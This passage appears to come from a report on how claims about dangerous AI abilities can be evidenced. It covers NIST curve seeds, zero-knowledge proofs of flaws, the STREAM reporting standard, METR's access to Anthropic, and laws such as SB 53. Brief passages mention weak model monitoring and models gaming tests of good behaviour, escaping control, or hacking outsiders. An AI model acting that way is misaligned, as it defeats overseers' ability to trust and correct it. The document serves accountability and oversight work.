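Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. He wrote his own version of the program to test Anthropic's claim. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the starting time for each curve and links to his code. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd block was the seed that NIST published.

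That can't be luck, because a 20-byte seed has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values. Someone who tried 10,000 blocks for every second of 1997 and 1998 would test about 6 × 10¹¹ blocks and have less than a one in 10³⁶ chance of hitting a particular seed by accident.

The answer also makes a backdoor much less plausible. One known idea for planting a weakness would have required choosing from about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Valsorda calculated that the NSA would have had only about 2³⁰ choices, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it. He also noted that the program produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing.

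This proof works so well because the answer was hard to find, easy to check and harmless to publish. A working exploit often has only the first two qualities. Even here, the proof shows only that the answer is correct, not how Claude got it. Valsorda's program would give the same result if Claude had needed a month, or if a person had suggested drand48.

### Proving a flaw without showing it

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, do more than a hash commitment. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true.

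A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether the friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

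For software, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this version of this program write outside its own memory". The two sides first agree on the exact program and on an automatic test for the harm. The researcher then runs the program on the secret input, turns every step of the run into equations, and produces a proof that the equations hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the input. Unlike a hash commitment, the proof shows that the flaw is real. A researcher could also prove that the text behind a published hash contains an input that works.

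*Cheesecloth* (2023), by Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, describes zero-knowledge proofs of already patched flaws in two pieces of real software, FFmpeg and OpenSSL. One of the flaws was Heartbleed, which let attackers read private data from a server's memory.

Proving that an attack works without revealing it is much harder for attacks like the ones Anthropic withheld in April. Proving that a program ran as claimed takes far more computing than running it, and an attack on a whole browser and the operating system beneath it can involve an enormous number of steps. Cuéllar and colleagues kept their proofs manageable partly by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran. For an unpatched flaw, that could tell an attacker where to look. Even naming the program and the type of harm gives something away, and attackers with a capable model might need only a small hint.

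The proof also covers only what the two sides wrote into the test. "Writes outside its memory" is much easier to define than "would let a criminal take over a hospital", so maintainers and researchers would still argue about severity.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that Anthropic knows a working input, but not whether Claude, an employee or a rival firm found it. Even a thousand such proofs would not show that a new model was better than the last one, and neither would a long list of patches.

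## What a claim should show, and who can require it

Readers can't judge a developer's claim that a new model is better than the last one unless the developer explains how it tested both. Reports on dangerous abilities often leave out basic facts about the tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. The team included people from METR and SecureBio and took advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

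### What STREAM asks for

STREAM scores a report on 28 criteria, giving a full point, half a point or nothing for each. Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, so a report on a multiple-choice test with a human comparison group would have to meet 20 of them. STREAM also requires the developer to put everything in one document, whereas readers of the Mythos Preview launch had to piece the evidence together from an announcement, a technical post and a system card.

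The first criteria concern the threat, and require the developer to say who might misuse which ability, and how. The developer also has to say which scores would show that a model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one of STREAM's examples, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. A developer that publishes such a threshold in advance can't change it unnoticed after seeing the result. Readers can also spot a threshold that no model could cross, as may have happened in Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.

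The next group covers the number of questions in the test, the form of the answers, who wrote the answer key and who marked the answers. The number of questions matters because small tests give imprecise scores. A model that scores 60 per cent on 48 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so nobody could be confident that it was better than a model that scored 50. The form matters because a model can sometimes guess a multiple-choice answer from clues in the wording. For o3, OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change might compare the score with older ones. If an AI model marked the answers, the developer should name it, because models can give higher marks to answers from models in the same family.

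STREAM also recommends reporting how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. The developer should name the exact version it tested and say whether the safeguards were on, since refusals can lower a score.

STREAM asks developers to report the average or best score, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the effect of changing the test conditions. If they compare the model with people, they should say who those people were and how they took the test, because "above the human average" could mean better than virologists or better than members of the public.

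The last group concerns the developer's conclusions. The developer should say what result would have proved it wrong, what it expects from models in the near future, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Developers rarely volunteer those last two facts, but they would help outsiders a great deal, because a confident conclusion is less convincing if staff had little time to reach it or some of them objected.

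Some of this information could help an attacker. A developer can omit such details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishes that body's statement about them.

STREAM scores only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a bad test if it describes the test well enough for readers to see that it is bad. The standard also can't detect made-up numbers. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which rigged the emissions tests of its diesel cars. No reporting form would have exposed that, but outsiders could buy the cars and measure the exhaust on the road.

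### A list for hacking claims

McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Hacking tests need a few additions. Cost matters more, because an attacker has to pay for every attempt, including the failures. The target's defences matter too. And because software makers can fix flaws, a developer can usually set a date for publishing what it withholds. A hacking claim should state:

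- what the testers measured (finding flaws, developing exploits or completing whole attacks) and which defences the target had
- one or two example tasks, and whether they are typical
- how skilled people did on the same tasks, and how long they took
- how hard the testers tried, including the tools, instructions and human help the model received
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off
- how many times the model tried each task
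- what all the attempts cost, including the failed ones
- how uncertain the result is
- who checked it, and who paid them
- what the developer is withholding, why, and until when

Of the items listed, only the example tasks are likely to help an attacker, and for those a developer can use flaws that already have patches, as Carlini and colleagues did. A claim of a jump in capability also needs a comparison with earlier and rival models, so that readers can check whether the result is ahead of the trend.

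### Ranking the evidence

Two claims can follow the list equally well and still deserve different amounts of trust. From weakest to strongest, the evidence for a claim may be:

1. A bare assertion. Readers have only the speaker's reputation to go on.
2. The developer's own score. A number can later turn out to be wrong, so publishing one carries some risk, but the developer chose the test and ran it.
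3. A rerun on a public test. Somebody else runs the model on tasks that everyone can inspect, as Lee and Brumley did with GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.
4. An evaluator with access. An outside body can switch off the safeguards, read the failed attempts and use tests that the developer has never seen.
5. Reproduction by anyone. Readers can repeat the result without asking permission.
6. Measured effects in the world, such as flaws fixed, break-ins suffered or, in biology, experiments completed by people who would otherwise have failed.

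The order is a rule of thumb. A conclusion from an evaluator who isn't allowed to publish anything else can be less convincing than a rerun whose every step is public, and a rerun on a saturated test adds little. Effects in the world come last because no test can fully replace them, but they often have several causes, so they are strong evidence only when somebody has separated the model's contribution from everything else that changed.

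| Announcement | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026: AI will transform attack and defence within months | Bare assertion | A probability and an event that would prove it wrong |
| Anthropic, November 2025: Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign | Developer's own figure | A way of counting, and records that an outsider can audit |
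| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview is a leap in developing exploits | Evaluator with access (AISI) | A rerun of the larger benchmarks by someone other than Anthropic |
| Anthropic, October 2026: the seeds of the NIST curves came from an ordinary random number generator | Reproduction by anyone | Nothing for the answer itself, but proof of how Claude found it |
| Mozilla, April 2026: Mythos Preview led to 271 security fixes in Firefox | Measured effects | The same search with an older model on the same budget |

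The third claim is better supported than it was in April, when most of the evidence was Anthropic's own scores. Support for the second claim hasn't changed in a year.

### A model announcement

Suppose that an invented company, Larch, has trained a model that is ahead of the trend in developing exploits. It could write:

> Larch 3 is better than earlier models at turning known browser flaws into working exploits. It exploited 58 of the 200 flaws we tested (29 per cent, range 23 to 36). Larch 2 exploited 21 and the best rival model 34. The two-year trend predicted 40, so Larch 3 is about four months ahead of it (range one to seven). Each model had three attempts and $300 per flaw, with its safeguards off and the browser's defences on. Experts with two days per flaw exploited 9 of 20 chosen at random. We did not test defended networks, or how well Larch 3 finds flaws. Tarn Labs, which we paid,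 reran the test on 50 of the flaws and got 13 exploits. We are withholding our exploits until 1 March 2027 and have published their hashes.

The first sentence names one skill, so nobody can read it as a claim about hacking in general. Larch could truthfully have said that the new model was almost three times as good as the old one, since 58 is 2.8 times 21. The trend figure shows that most of that gain was expected from the trend, but that there was also a jump beyond it. The predicted 40 is 20 per cent of the flaws, which is below the bottom of the range, and even the low estimate puts Larch 3 a month ahead of the trend.

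Readers need the number of attempts because extra tries raise the score. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of single attempts would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 66 per cent of the time. Readers can also work out the cost of each working exploit, which was up to about $1,000, failures included, since the whole test cost at most $60,000.

Human experts succeeded on 45 per cent of their flaws, which makes the model look less frightening, though 20 flaws are too few to estimate the size of their lead well. Tarn Labs' result of 13 out of 50, or 26 per cent, is close to Larch's own figure, and readers know who paid for the check. The flaws already have patches, but users take time to install them, so a short delay is reasonable. The hash commitments stop Larch from swapping in better exploits later.

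Larch does not forecast any harm. To warn that criminals would soon do the same, it would need to add a probability, an event and a date. The announcement is also dull, so a marketing department would probably want to cut everything after the second sentence.

### What evaluators with access may see and say

Under STREAM, readers sometimes have to trust an independent body's account of evidence they can't see. How far they can trust it depends on what the developer lets that body see and publish. The best documented example is METR's work with Anthropic during 2026, which concerned misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) and the use of AI to speed up AI research. But the same problems would arise with hacking or biology.

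Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR read a fuller, internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

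Some of the examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read the whole public version would therefore have been too reassured. Because of METR's review, the public now knows that the omitted examples suggest weaker monitoring, but it still can't judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

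This was a light review based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Readers could know this only because METR published a statement about it. METR regularly makes such statements. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that no company had removed anything important to the conclusions except where noted.

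Five days before the October review came out, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get much deeper access, similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is doing this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

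The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Deeper access had given METR better evidence but also more information it had to keep confidential, so readers had to take more on trust than before.

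Comparing the public and private versions of a document can reveal a lot. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

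If the estimate was right, the public statement was accurate but understated how close the figure was to 2. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might picture 1.3 or 1.5, but would be unlikely to guess 1.97. The difference mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

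Evaluators also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The claim relied partly on a survey of staff, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. It accepted the conclusion because later tests, including its own, suggested that the model couldn't automate research, but it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reader who looked only at METR's verdict would not have learned that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

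In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, and METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

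Gyges was writing in September, a month before Anthropic gave up its veto. METR has since criticised the company strongly in public, which is decent evidence that the social ties haven't silenced it. But the point about power still holds, because Anthropic lets METR in by choice and can end the arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The only thing that might deter Anthropic from ending it is the prospect of an embarrassing protest from METR.

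Even a better-protected evaluator would face a harder problem. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because it was trained to do well on such tests. An accountant can check a company's books against rules that the whole profession knows, but an AI evaluator, even with full access, has to rely largely on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't challenge or improve that judgement. Hacking ability is easier to test because a program can check whether an exploit works, and biology is somewhere in between.

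### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law that comes closest to regulating claims about dangerous AI. It forbids developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. As written, this covers exaggeration as well as understatement. A literally true statement can break the law if it misleads.

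The ban is narrow because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by size and cause. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a model had found 500 flaws in a browser might well fall outside the ban. The law also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

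A letter from Anthropic to Congress shows how hard the line would be to draw. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and not as evidence that the model had bad goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. To use SB 53 against a statement like that, the attorney general would first have to show that it concerned a risk of the required size, and then that Anthropic had no reasonable basis for it at the time. (Amodei says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.)

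SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, including the results and how much outsiders took part. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. These descriptions are similar to METR's redaction statements, except that the developer writes them.

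The European Union asks for much more detail, but most of it goes to officials. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. They must explain how they ran and scored the tests, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and how its scores compare with people's, and include a few random samples of its answers. The code covers hacking as well as chemical and biological weapons, so in substance it is close to STREAM.

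Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They only have to give the public a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer for giving false or misleading answers to its formal requests for information, but this doesn't protect people who read the developer's press releases.

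### American federal rules and the stock market

The United States has no comparable federal law. Constantin reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a process for benchmarking advanced models, but the process is classified. It may improve what officials know, but the public would again hear only their conclusions. Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge specifies little about what those auditors or evaluators may publish.

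Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news site Transformer (December 2026), describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models tested and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would meet Gyges's objection that a developer can send its evaluators away. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's ban on misleading statements would stay in force. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's leaked draft bill, by contrast, would have overridden much state law.

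Securities law already applies, and it has stronger penalties. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, a company may not mislead investors by making a false statement about anything important or by leaving out an important fact that its other statements need to be accurate. Both investors and the government can sue. The rule can cover a technical claim in a blog post if investors would care about it, and the ability of Anthropic's models is a large part of what its shareholders are paying for.

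The rule covers understatement too. In April 1964 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur issued a press release that played down rumours of a big copper find in Ontario. Four days later it announced a major discovery, and people who sold their shares in between lost out. A federal appeals court ruled in 1968 that a misleading press release could break Rule 10b-5 if it was likely to influence investors, even if the company had not been trading its own shares.

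But the rule protects people who buy and sell shares, and their interests differ from those of a hospital deciding how fast to patch. Investors who sue must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. A company can usually stay silent unless another rule requires disclosure. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise as something no sensible investor would rely on, so a lawyer might prefer "a leap in these cyber skills" to "58 of 200 flaws", which can be proved false.

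### What none of these texts requires

None of these laws or codes requires a developer to tell the public how a new result compares with the earlier trend, how many attempts failed, or what the attempts cost. A developer can announce a jump in capability before anyone outside the company has repeated the test. It can also withhold the evidence without saying when it will publish it, since even SB 53 requires only a reason for withholding it. The developer does not have to correct a newspaper that exaggerates its result.

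A developer that has a dangerous new model but hasn't released it generally doesn't have to tell the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but those summaries are not public announcements. SB 53 and the EU code bind only developers, not a government that issues a forecast with no evidence or a sceptic who declares a model harmless.

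Customers could demand some of this without waiting for a general law. SecureBio proposes that the US government should buy or use only models that have been through independent biological testing. It also suggests protecting developers from some lawsuits if they submit their models to testing and deal with the risks testers find. At present, companies often decide what an evaluator may test, and nobody makes them act on the results.

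A government buyer could add the ten items on the hacking list to its contracts and require an answer to each or a reason for leaving it out. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would test models for safety and give those that pass a seal of approval. Developers with the most to hide could choose not to take part.
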